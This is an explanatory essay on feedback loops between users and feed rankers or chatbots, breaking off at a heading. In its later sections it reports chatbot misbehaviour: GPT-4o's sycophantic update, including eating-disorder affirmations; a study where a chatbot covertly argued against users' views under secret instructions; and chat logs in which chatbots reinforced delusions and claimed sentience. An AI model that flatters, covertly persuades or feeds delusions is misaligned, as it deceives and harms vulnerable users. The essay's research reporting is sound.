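Suppose a user likes football and cooking equally and clicks on both at the same rate. If 70 per cent of the posts in the feed are about football, then about 70 per cent of the clicks will be too. The ranker favours whatever did well last time. It shows each topic in proportion to the square of its share of the clicks in the previous round. If *s* is football's share of those clicks, its share of the next feed is

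*s*′ = *s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

The first feed is evenly split. The user clicks on 20 posts, and 11 of them happen to be about football, which is 55 per cent. If the later clicks match the feed exactly, this happens:

| Round | Football's share after a 55% start | Football's share after a 45% start |
|---|---|---|
| First clicks | 55% | 45% |
| Second feed | 60% | 40% |
| Third feed | 69% | 31% |
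| Fourth feed | 83% | 17% |
| Fifth feed | 96% | 4% |

A difference of two clicks in the first round decides whether the user ends up with a football feed or a cooking feed. An exact split of ten clicks each would avoid both outcomes, but a user with no preference splits their clicks evenly only about 18 per cent of the time.

The designer wrote a rule that treats the topics alike, and the user didn't care which one appeared. Someone who read the ranker's code could work out that one topic would come to dominate the feed, but not which one, because that depends on the first few clicks.

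The outcome depends heavily on squaring the share. If the ranker used the plain share, football would stay at 55 per cent apart from chance drift. If it used the square root, the share would fall to 52.5 per cent and then to about 51, and the effect of the early accident would fade. In this example, the exponent is written in the code. A real ranker may have no such line, and how strongly its feed follows past clicks depends on the learned parameters, the multipliers, the frequency of retraining and the users. Real users also get bored, and if they click less on the fifteenth football post in a row, that weakens the loop.

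The example has a mathematical shortcut, because each round squares the odds in favour of football. Nobody knows of such a shortcut for a real feed with millions of users, so its behaviour is a good candidate for weak emergence in Bedau's sense.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A performative prediction can also make itself wrong. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that this can be the purpose in medicine, where doctors predict an illness partly so that they can prevent it.

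In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, since any influential forecast would change the economy it described. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecast can influence the outcome and still come true. Let *R*(*ŷ*) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the prediction *ŷ*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If *R* has no jumps, at least one prediction satisfies *y*\* = *R*(*y*\*), so it comes true after publication. This is because the graph of *R* starts on or above the diagonal line *y* = *ŷ* and ends on or below it, so it has to meet the line.

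The football example has three such predictions: 0, 50 and 100 per cent. The theorem guarantees that at least one exists, but it doesn't determine which one a feed will reach.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning. The standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source. In their version, a model with parameters θ produces its own data, *D*(θ), once people start using it. Each retraining chooses the parameters that would have done best on the data the last model produced:

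θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, *D*(θₖ))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data collected while people use it returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because nothing in that data contradicts them, even if a different model would have a lower average loss once people used it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. ε measures how far the data move when the parameters move, β how sensitive the loss's slope is to the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. In the football example, retraining leads away from an even split, and the distance from it roughly doubles at first,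 from 5 points to 10 to 19. The theorem applies only to losses with a single well-defined minimum, which deep networks don't have, so it gives little assurance about real feeds.

There are now two ways for a model to predict well. If φ is the current model and θ its replacement, the loss after release splits into two parts:

Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

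The first term is the new model's loss on the existing data, which ordinary learning reduces. The term in brackets is the change in loss when people's behaviour changes in response to the new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "steering" to mean reducing the loss through this change in behaviour.

Suppose the old ranker showed an even mix and the new one predicts that 96 per cent of clicks will go to football. On the old data, this prediction has an average loss of 1.63, far worse than the 0.69 from predicting an even split. But the new ranker also fills 96 per cent of the feed with football, the clicks follow, and its loss falls to 0.17. Steering accounts for this change of −1.46. The ranker has become much more accurate without learning anything true about what the user prefers.

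Accuracy is therefore a poor defence of a feed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always find predictions that influence outcomes and still pass demanding tests of accuracy. According to the paper, such predictions are not always desirable.

The platform also can't tell from its records whether this user differs from a real football fan. To find out, it would have to show the user an even mix for a while and see whether the clicks evened out too.

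### The same songs in eight worlds

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment called Music Lab that came close to rerunning history. They invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw only the titles and the bands' names. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with zero downloads.

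In the worlds where people could see the counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs were less popular. The hits also differed from world to world. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

In the first half of the experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second half, the site listed them by number of downloads, and both the inequality and the differences between worlds increased. This ranking used no learned model and followed one rule that everyone could see, but nobody could have used that rule to predict which song would win.

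Salganik and Watts later tested the effect of false popularity by reversing the download ranking partway through, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. Many songs then gained or lost real downloads in line with their false rank, although the very best ones climbed back over time. A feedback loop can therefore make an accidental ranking last, but what people like still affects the outcome.

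### What engagement ranking adds

Real feeds have only one history, so researchers usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one.

When Twitter introduced its ranker in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on a chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues at Twitter used this group to measure amplification, which is how much further a politician's posts reached among users with the ranked feed. They studied nearly two million accounts in 2020. The ranker amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries; Germany was the exception. It did not generally amplify the extremes more than the centre.

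These researchers worked for Twitter and had access to the ranker, but they could not explain the pattern. Twitter said at the time that the cause was much harder to find because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform. For example, right-wing politicians may have written posts that drew more replies, or their followers may have been more active.

Smitha Milli and colleagues ran an outside audit of Twitter's ranker in February 2023 and published it in 2025. They collected posts the ranker selected for 806 users and posts the same people would have seen in chronological order, and asked the users about both. Of the political posts the ranker selected, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent of the political posts the ranker selected and 38 per cent of those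 in the chronological feed.

The users slightly preferred the ranker's selection overall, but not its selection of political posts. A ranker can correctly predict that a user will reply to an infuriating post, even though the user may wish it had not appeared.

### Switching the ranker off

Showing that a ranker selects angrier posts does not show that it changes what people think. The largest attempt to test for this effect was a collaboration between academics and Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some of a sample of more than 40,000 consenting users to a chronological feed for three months.

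These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw uncivil language less often. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

A companion study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested the idea that people become more extreme because they mostly see posts they agree with. About half of what a typical Facebook user saw came from politically like-minded sources. The researchers cut that share by about a third for some of the study's 23,377 users over three months, and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes they had listed in advance.

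Both results are evidence against the claim that a feed's ranking steadily polarises its users. But almost all the participants had used a ranked feed for years before the experiment, and switching it off for three months might not undo any effect it had already had.

### Switching it on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested both directions. X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before the study, 76 per cent had used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one.

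Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one had these effects:

| Outcome | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration | +4.7 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 |
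| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 |

Switching the ranker off had no significant effect on any of these. A small sample can't be the reason, because about 3,800 people started on the ranked feed, compared with about 1,200 on the chronological one. Switching the ranker on or off didn't change which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

The likely explanation is a feedback loop through the accounts people follow. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological one (27 per cent against 22) and far fewer by news organisations (11 against 27). Some people who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists it had shown them. Gauthier and colleagues found that these people's chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone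 who then turned the ranker off would still see those posts.

This would also explain Meta's null result, because a chronological feed still shows people posts from the accounts they follow. And it would explain why people became less polarised on political issues when they left Facebook for a few weeks in 2018, which cut them off from those accounts.

The explanation isn't certain, however. The 24 per cent had chosen the chronological feed themselves, and people who do that may respond differently to a ranker. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference between the effects of switching the ranker on and switching it off, but Gauthier and colleagues could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and the effect seemed concentrated among Republicans and independents.

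### Moving hostile posts

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed only part of the feed's ranking. They asked 1,256 X users to install a browser extension during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The extension used a language model to check political posts for hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For ten days it moved such posts down some users' feeds, and in a separate experiment it moved them up.

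People who saw fewer of these posts became warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became colder. Each shift was small, a little over two points on a scale from 0 to 100, but the change to the feed was also small.

This result can be reconciled with the other experiments, which found no effect on such feelings. The extension picked out the posts most likely to matter, while switching from a ranked to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for instance, the chronological feed had less incivility but more politics. Together, the experiments suggest that the order of a feed can affect hostility between parties, but they don't show that current rankers have increased it much.

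### Filter bubbles and information cocoons

A "filter bubble" is a feed that personalisation has narrowed until it mostly confirms what the user already likes or believes. Chinese researchers more often say "information cocoon", which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined in 2006. Lin and Chen (2023), in *The epistemic ethical concerns involving algorithms in intelligent communication*, treat the two as the same thing and describe cases at ByteDance's news app Toutiao and at Facebook. They blame both the rankers and the companies that let them run without human intervention. Case studies like these have no comparison feed, so they can't separate the ranker's effects from the users' own choices.

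For an experiment in *如何实现"黑箱"下的算法治理？* ("How can algorithms be governed under a black box?"), Zhang Nan, Yan Tao and Zhang Teng (2024) created seven accounts for invented users on each of four popular Chinese apps, two for news and two for short videos. On each app, five accounts liked or saved posts on a single subject, such as military affairs or food, and two only scrolled. Each account viewed 300 items in ten sessions over six days in February 2022.

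On one news app, 3 of the first 30 posts shown to the military account were on its subject, compared with 29 of 30 in the ninth session. Accounts that only scrolled continued to get varied feeds. One of the video apps was less responsive, with about 60 per cent of its later posts matching the account's interest. The other news app seemed to tailor its feed to the phone instead of the account, so different accounts on the same phone got much the same feed.

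Zhang and colleagues report that matching posts made up over 90 per cent of the last three sessions on two of the apps, but their table for the first news app gives an average of about 80 per cent, ranging from 57 for celebrity news to 91 for food and military affairs. Even at that average, the feed narrowed rapidly. The app also promoted other topics, showing the celebrity-news account 96 unrequested items about strange and sensational events.

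The experiment measures how the ranker responds to a simulated user that clicks on military news by a fixed rule. Because that rule never changes, the experiment can't measure the other half of the loop, how the ranker affects a person's interests.

Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' own choices. They had bots replay the viewing histories of real people and then follow only the recommendations. Bots that started with the histories of heavy viewers of partisan videos then saw less partisan material than those viewers did, which suggests that the viewers' own choices kept them watching it. When a bot switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting its partisan history after about 30 videos.

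Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 9,000 people video recommendations that were either balanced or slanted to one side. The slant affected what they watched but had little effect on their opinions. Research on Google Search has found that the news people click on is more partisan than the news the search engine shows them.

The evidence that feeds are narrow is therefore much better than the evidence that they change opinions. A feed full of recipes is narrow too, but there is little reason to expect it to polarise its users. Most of these studies also lasted weeks at most, so they would have missed an effect that built up slowly over ten years.

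### Why causes are hard to isolate

Experiments on individual users miss part of a ranker's effect, because users affect one another. Suppose that 10 per cent of posts were angry before a platform introduced its ranker. Users then notice that angry posts get more attention and write more of them, so the share rises to 20 per cent. The ranker also ranks these posts higher, so they fill 25 per cent of a typical feed. Researchers who move a few thousand users to a chronological feed will compare 25 per cent with 20 and report an effect of 5 points. The full effect is 15 points, but the comparison misses the other 10 because both groups read posts by people who have adapted to the ranker.

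Something like this may have happened at Facebook, which changed its ranker in 2018 to favour posts that drew comments and other interactions. According to internal documents reported by *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021, European political parties told the company that the change had pushed them towards more negative messages. An experiment that changed only readers' feeds would have missed such a shift in what parties posted.

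Music Lab avoided the problem by giving each group of visitors a separate copy of the site. Nobody can do the same with X, because that would require running eight copies of the platform with different people writing in each.

The ranker may also change partway through a study. Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the 2020 election, while experiments were running there. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues calculated in 2024 that these changes cut the share of news from untrustworthy sources in users' feeds by at least 24 per cent. The comparison between the two groups remains valid because the experimenters assigned people at random. But they compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranker, so the results may apply less to Facebook in an ordinary month. Outsiders may not know about such a change, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge about their own study.

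Outsiders have also lost access to much of the data they once had. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024. Researchers now rely instead on browser extensions, paid participants and fake accounts. These methods can show what a ranker delivers, but they reach few people and usually can't reveal what the ranker predicted or which posts it considered but didn't show.

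### What X's published code leaves out

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind its feed, along with the multipliers for its main ranking model. The multiplier was 0.5 for a predicted like, 13.5 for a predicted reply, 75 for a predicted reply that the post's author then engaged with, and −369 for a predicted report. If all the probabilities were equal, one reply counted as much as 27 likes, and one report cancelled 738 likes.

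The release was useful because it showed outsiders what the company had chosen to reward. For example, a reply counted as much as 27 likes. But the release did not include the trained parameters or the data behind them, so outsiders could not calculate the probabilities that those multipliers applied to, such as how likely the model predicted someone was to reply to a particular person's posts.

In January 2026 X published the code of a new ranker, built on the same kind of network as its chatbot, Grok. The developers said they had removed every hand-made feature and most hand-written rules, so the network learns what is relevant from each user's history. The release listed the actions the network predicts but left out the values of the multipliers. Even if every line is public, readers can learn less from this kind of ranker's code than from the old one's, because the ranking depends more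 on learned parameters and less on written rules.

Since March 2022, China has required companies to file descriptions of their recommendation algorithms with the state, and by the end of 2023 the regulator had published 303 entries. Zhang and colleagues doubt that filings are enough. Officials may be unable to tell from code what a ranker will recommend, companies keep changing the ranker, and officials have no realistic population of users to test it on. They propose that regulators run large pools of invented accounts instead.

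The missing population seems the hardest of these to replace. In the football example, a regulator with the complete code would still need the user's first 20 clicks. With a real feed, the regulator would need to know how millions of people respond to the ranker and to one another. This supports the claim in *How Do Social Media Algorithms Appear?* that a feed's algorithm unfolds through use. The code still matters, because it helps determine whether the effect of a chance event grows or fades.

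### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on services that reach about 10 per cent of the EU's population each month. Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act* that these services must assess the risks their algorithms create, pay for independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data. They must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, added Reddit and Roblox to its list of platforms subject to them and ChatGPT to the equivalent list of search engines.

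The law also makes platforms state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. A platform could satisfy much of this requirement by saying that it favours topics the user has clicked on before. That statement would be true of both versions of the football ranker, even though the one with the square locks the user in and the one with the square root returns to an even mix.

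Offering a feed without profiling may also do less than its supporters hope. Most X users in the 2023 experiment already used the ranked feed, and switching it off did not change their political views.

In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed creates a feedback loop by recommending more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). In the Commission's view, the system treats repeated watching as a sign of interest (Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). A person who keeps watching weight-loss videos out of anxiety would leave much the same record as one who enjoys them.

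TikTok disputes the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok had already rejected a preliminary finding from February that features such as infinite scrolling are addictive.

The yearly risk reports under the Digital Services Act give outsiders less information than one might expect. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that some of the 2026 reports had not appeared by 1 December, and that they don't address whether companies keep their users safe. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) says that auditors have mostly checked procedures. X received the only critical audit of the first round and then changed its auditor.

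Researchers have two legal routes to data, one of which covers publicly accessible data. The Commission enforced this route against X in December 2025, when it fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access. According to dig.watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision confirmed that platforms can't use prices to restrict research or contractually forbid researchers from collecting public data themselves.

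In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, which gives the company six months to make the changes. It did so even though the board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient overall (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Researchers with access to a platform's research tool may still miss some of what the platform shows its users. Bekavac and Palmieri describe an audit in which researchers ran invented accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They recorded everything the platforms sent to those accounts, then requested the same posts through the official research tools. Instagram's tool excluded 49 per cent of them because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. Within weeks, 18 to 23 per cent of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, and the rate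 was about twice as high for political posts.

Much of the information about each post was missing too. TikTok sends 186 data fields for each post to a web browser, but its research tool provides only 32. The missing fields largely concern the platforms' own decisions, such as whether they had reduced a post's reach. Researchers could use the remaining data to study what people posted, but would have trouble finding out how the ranker treated those posts.

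Researchers can also take a second route and apply for platforms' internal data. *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2025) announced the detailed rules, under which national regulators vet researchers who want to study risks to the EU. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them.

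Under the rules, researchers may request the results of platforms' own A/B tests, in which companies give different versions of a feature to randomly chosen users. These results could show how a change to the ranker affects the people who receive it, with far larger samples than outsiders can recruit. But most A/B tests assign users individually, so they would still miss the angrier posts that people write once the ranker rewards them, because users in every test group can see those posts.

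## How chatbots and their users change each other

A chatbot's behaviour can change within a single conversation, without any retraining, because everything the user and the chatbot write becomes part of the input for the next reply. A feed also responds to what a user has just done, but the user mostly chooses among posts that other people wrote.

The effects can outlast the conversation. Many chatbots keep notes about a user and add them to the prompt in later sessions, so a theory a user developed with a chatbot on Monday may affect its replies on Thursday. Companies may also train later versions on users' ratings, in which case one person's approval helps shape the replies other users get.

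Suppose a chatbot starts by endorsing a user's false theory in 2 per cent of its replies. After an endorsement the user writes more confidently, and the next reply has a 90 per cent chance of endorsing the theory too. After a reply without an endorsement, the chance goes back to 2 per cent. In a long conversation, the share of endorsing replies approaches

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 17 per cent

where 0.10 is the chance that a reply without an endorsement follows one that has it. Another user asks for evidence after every endorsement, which cuts the 90 per cent to 50. With this user, the share approaches 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.50), or about 4 per cent. A tester who looked only at first replies would report 2 per cent, and nothing in that result would distinguish the two users.

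### An update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Four days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people and praised them too readily.

An anonymous complaint on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, describes a model that called users brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. Some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

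OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the causes. The company usually develops several changes to training separately, tests each one, and then combines them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, it scores replies using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

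Changes to training that look harmless one at a time can together teach a chatbot to flatter. Suppose training at first gives a candid reply 0.20 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that advantage by 0.08. Any one change still leaves the candid reply 0.12 ahead, but all three together put it 0.04 behind, so training starts to favour flattery even though nobody asked for it.

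OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its results on prepared prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and none of OpenAI's launch tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because the users had responded positively.

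An A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but also made them trust and prefer the model more. A company that measures only whether people like a model may therefore count the fault as an improvement.

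Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The company's explanation remained incomplete. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In the longer account, the company called its view an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have contributed. It did not publish a comparison of models trained with one change left out at a time, which would have shown how much each mattered. It also did not describe what had changed inside the model. Engineers could end the episode without this information by restoring the old parameters.

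Testing with prompts designed to elicit flattery would probably have revealed the model's flattery before release, without anyone looking inside the network. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding such tests. These tests can measure how often a model flatters people, but measuring how weeks of flattery affect them requires an experiment on people.

### A small bias, passed through a network

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a series of such experiments with 1,401 participants, though the judgements were simpler than those people usually bring to a chatbot. In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad. The researchers trained an image network on these 5,000 judgements and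 then showed its answers to 50 new people.

| Who judged the faces | Share of "more sad" answers |
|---|---|
| The first 50 people | 53% |
| The network trained on their answers | 65% |
| The new people, before they saw the network's answers | 50% |
| The new people, in the first of six blocks with the network | 51% |
| The new people, in the last block | 61% |

In the blocks with the network, people judged each set before they saw the network's answer for it. They can't simply have copied that answer, so they must have learned a general tendency from its earlier answers.

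The network exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were noisy. If people's answers had nothing to do with the faces but were "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, a network could best predict them by answering "more sad" every time, which would be right in 53 per cent of cases. Glickman and Sharot tried this with random labels and got exactly that result. When they used accurate labels and switched just enough of them to create a 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

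When another group of 50 people saw answers from humans, their bias did not grow. Part of the difference came from what people believed about the source. Participants who disagreed with a human's answer changed their own 11 per cent of the time, but 32 per cent of the time when the researchers had told them it came from an AI.

A second experiment, with 120 people, used simple hand-written algorithms to estimate how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. People who worked with an algorithm that guessed too high began to guess slightly too high themselves, and people who worked with an accurate one became more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about the same size. In a third experiment, people looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men. When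 shown six faces and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager, they chose the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

These experiments include every step of a feedback loop, but Glickman and Sharot did not connect the last step back to the first by training a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first network. It is therefore unknown whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade. None of the three main experiments used a chatbot, and participants could not choose whether to see the system's output.

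### Eight weeks of quiet argument

People choose what to discuss with a chatbot in everyday use, and this can limit its influence on them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered US voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants kept the ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

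| Outcome, in the direction of the argument | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect on support for the monthly payment was too small to distinguish from zero. The weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the influence was building up.

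One reason is that people in the covert group seldom encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third of them had been in a conversation where basic income came up. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered the subject. It came up in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. The covert instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points, so Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those people by dividing the overall effect, 0.034, by 0.51. The result, about 0.07, is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert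 arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing may explain some of the remainder. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a covert argument might have been weeks old when they measured its effect. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received one was 0.14. The comparison is rough because people's own behaviour determined who was in that group.

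Covert persuasion worked better when the researchers assigned the topic. During the warm-up weeks, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.10 three weeks later. Hidden influence can therefore work, despite the weak result on basic income. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, or give it less restrained instructions, though people might notice. Even with the cautious instructions, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

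The two studies show that short tests can underestimate or overestimate the effects of long interactions. After 50 trials with the biased network, people's judgements of faces had hardly changed, so a test that stopped there would have missed an effect that reached 11 points. A single assigned conversation about basic income, by contrast, suggested an effect about ten times as large as the one eight weeks of covert argument produced. No standard correction would fix both errors. The network gave its answer on every trial, while the chatbot could argue only when a suitable subject came up. Finding out how often that happens requires data on how people actually use a product.

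### Long conversations and delusions

The voters seldom brought up basic income, and the chatbot argued against their views. But someone preoccupied with a theory about secret messages may bring it up in every conversation, and a sycophantic chatbot will tend to agree. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes how the cases reported in the news usually develop. People start with practical questions and move on to personal ones, and the chatbot's agreement strengthens their increasingly unrealistic beliefs. This is popularly called "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis.

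Doctors have published several cases, but the patients' symptoms often had another possible cause. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but they attribute the psychosis itself to drugs. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old who came to spend most evenings alone with an AI system, but doctors had diagnosed psychosis before his parents reported this. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers, but she also arrived at hospital with a mild fever, total insomnia and confusion.

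Reviews that count cases also need careful reading. The numbered cases in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* include an expert commentary and a review of other research, so not every case is a patient.

The most detailed evidence comes from chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, and on a sample its labels matched the researchers' about 78 per cent of the time. By this count, 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages.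 Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side.

The logs leave little doubt that the chatbots reinforced some delusions. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers recruited people who had come to harm, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people already deeply involved may be more likely to write them.

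In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With hundreds of millions of users, that is hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them would have been ill anyway. A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues found that about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, 500 million users would include about 135,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of these people would also talk to a chatbot more because they were becoming ill and sleeping less, so heavy use before a diagnosis is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the illness.

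AI psychosis may not have a single cause. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's vulnerability interacts with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. If they are right, replies that are harmless to most users could seriously harm a few.

Controlled studies can separate these influences on the chatbot's side. In *DelusionEval* (2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues gave newer models 589 excerpts from the real chatbot conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions, and had each model write the next reply. Every model behaved better than the original chatbots on most measures, but none avoided delusional behaviour entirely. Such behaviour, which includes endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, appeared in 15.6 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies.

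Part of the improvement comes from how the researchers chose the conversations. They selected passages where the original chatbot had behaved badly, so any model will tend to look better on a second attempt. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored 50.3 per cent when the researchers ran it again, against 86.2 per cent in the logs.

Conversation length also mattered. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, a model's rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user mentioned suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Single-question safety tests would not detect this increase. The researchers could also check that the effect of length on delusional replies was not due only to the number of such replies already in the transcript.

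Even this test does not show how users would respond to the new model. The next message in the transcript was always the one the user had written to the original chatbot, so the new model could not calm the user with a more sensible reply or do further damage with a worse one.

### When the other user is a model

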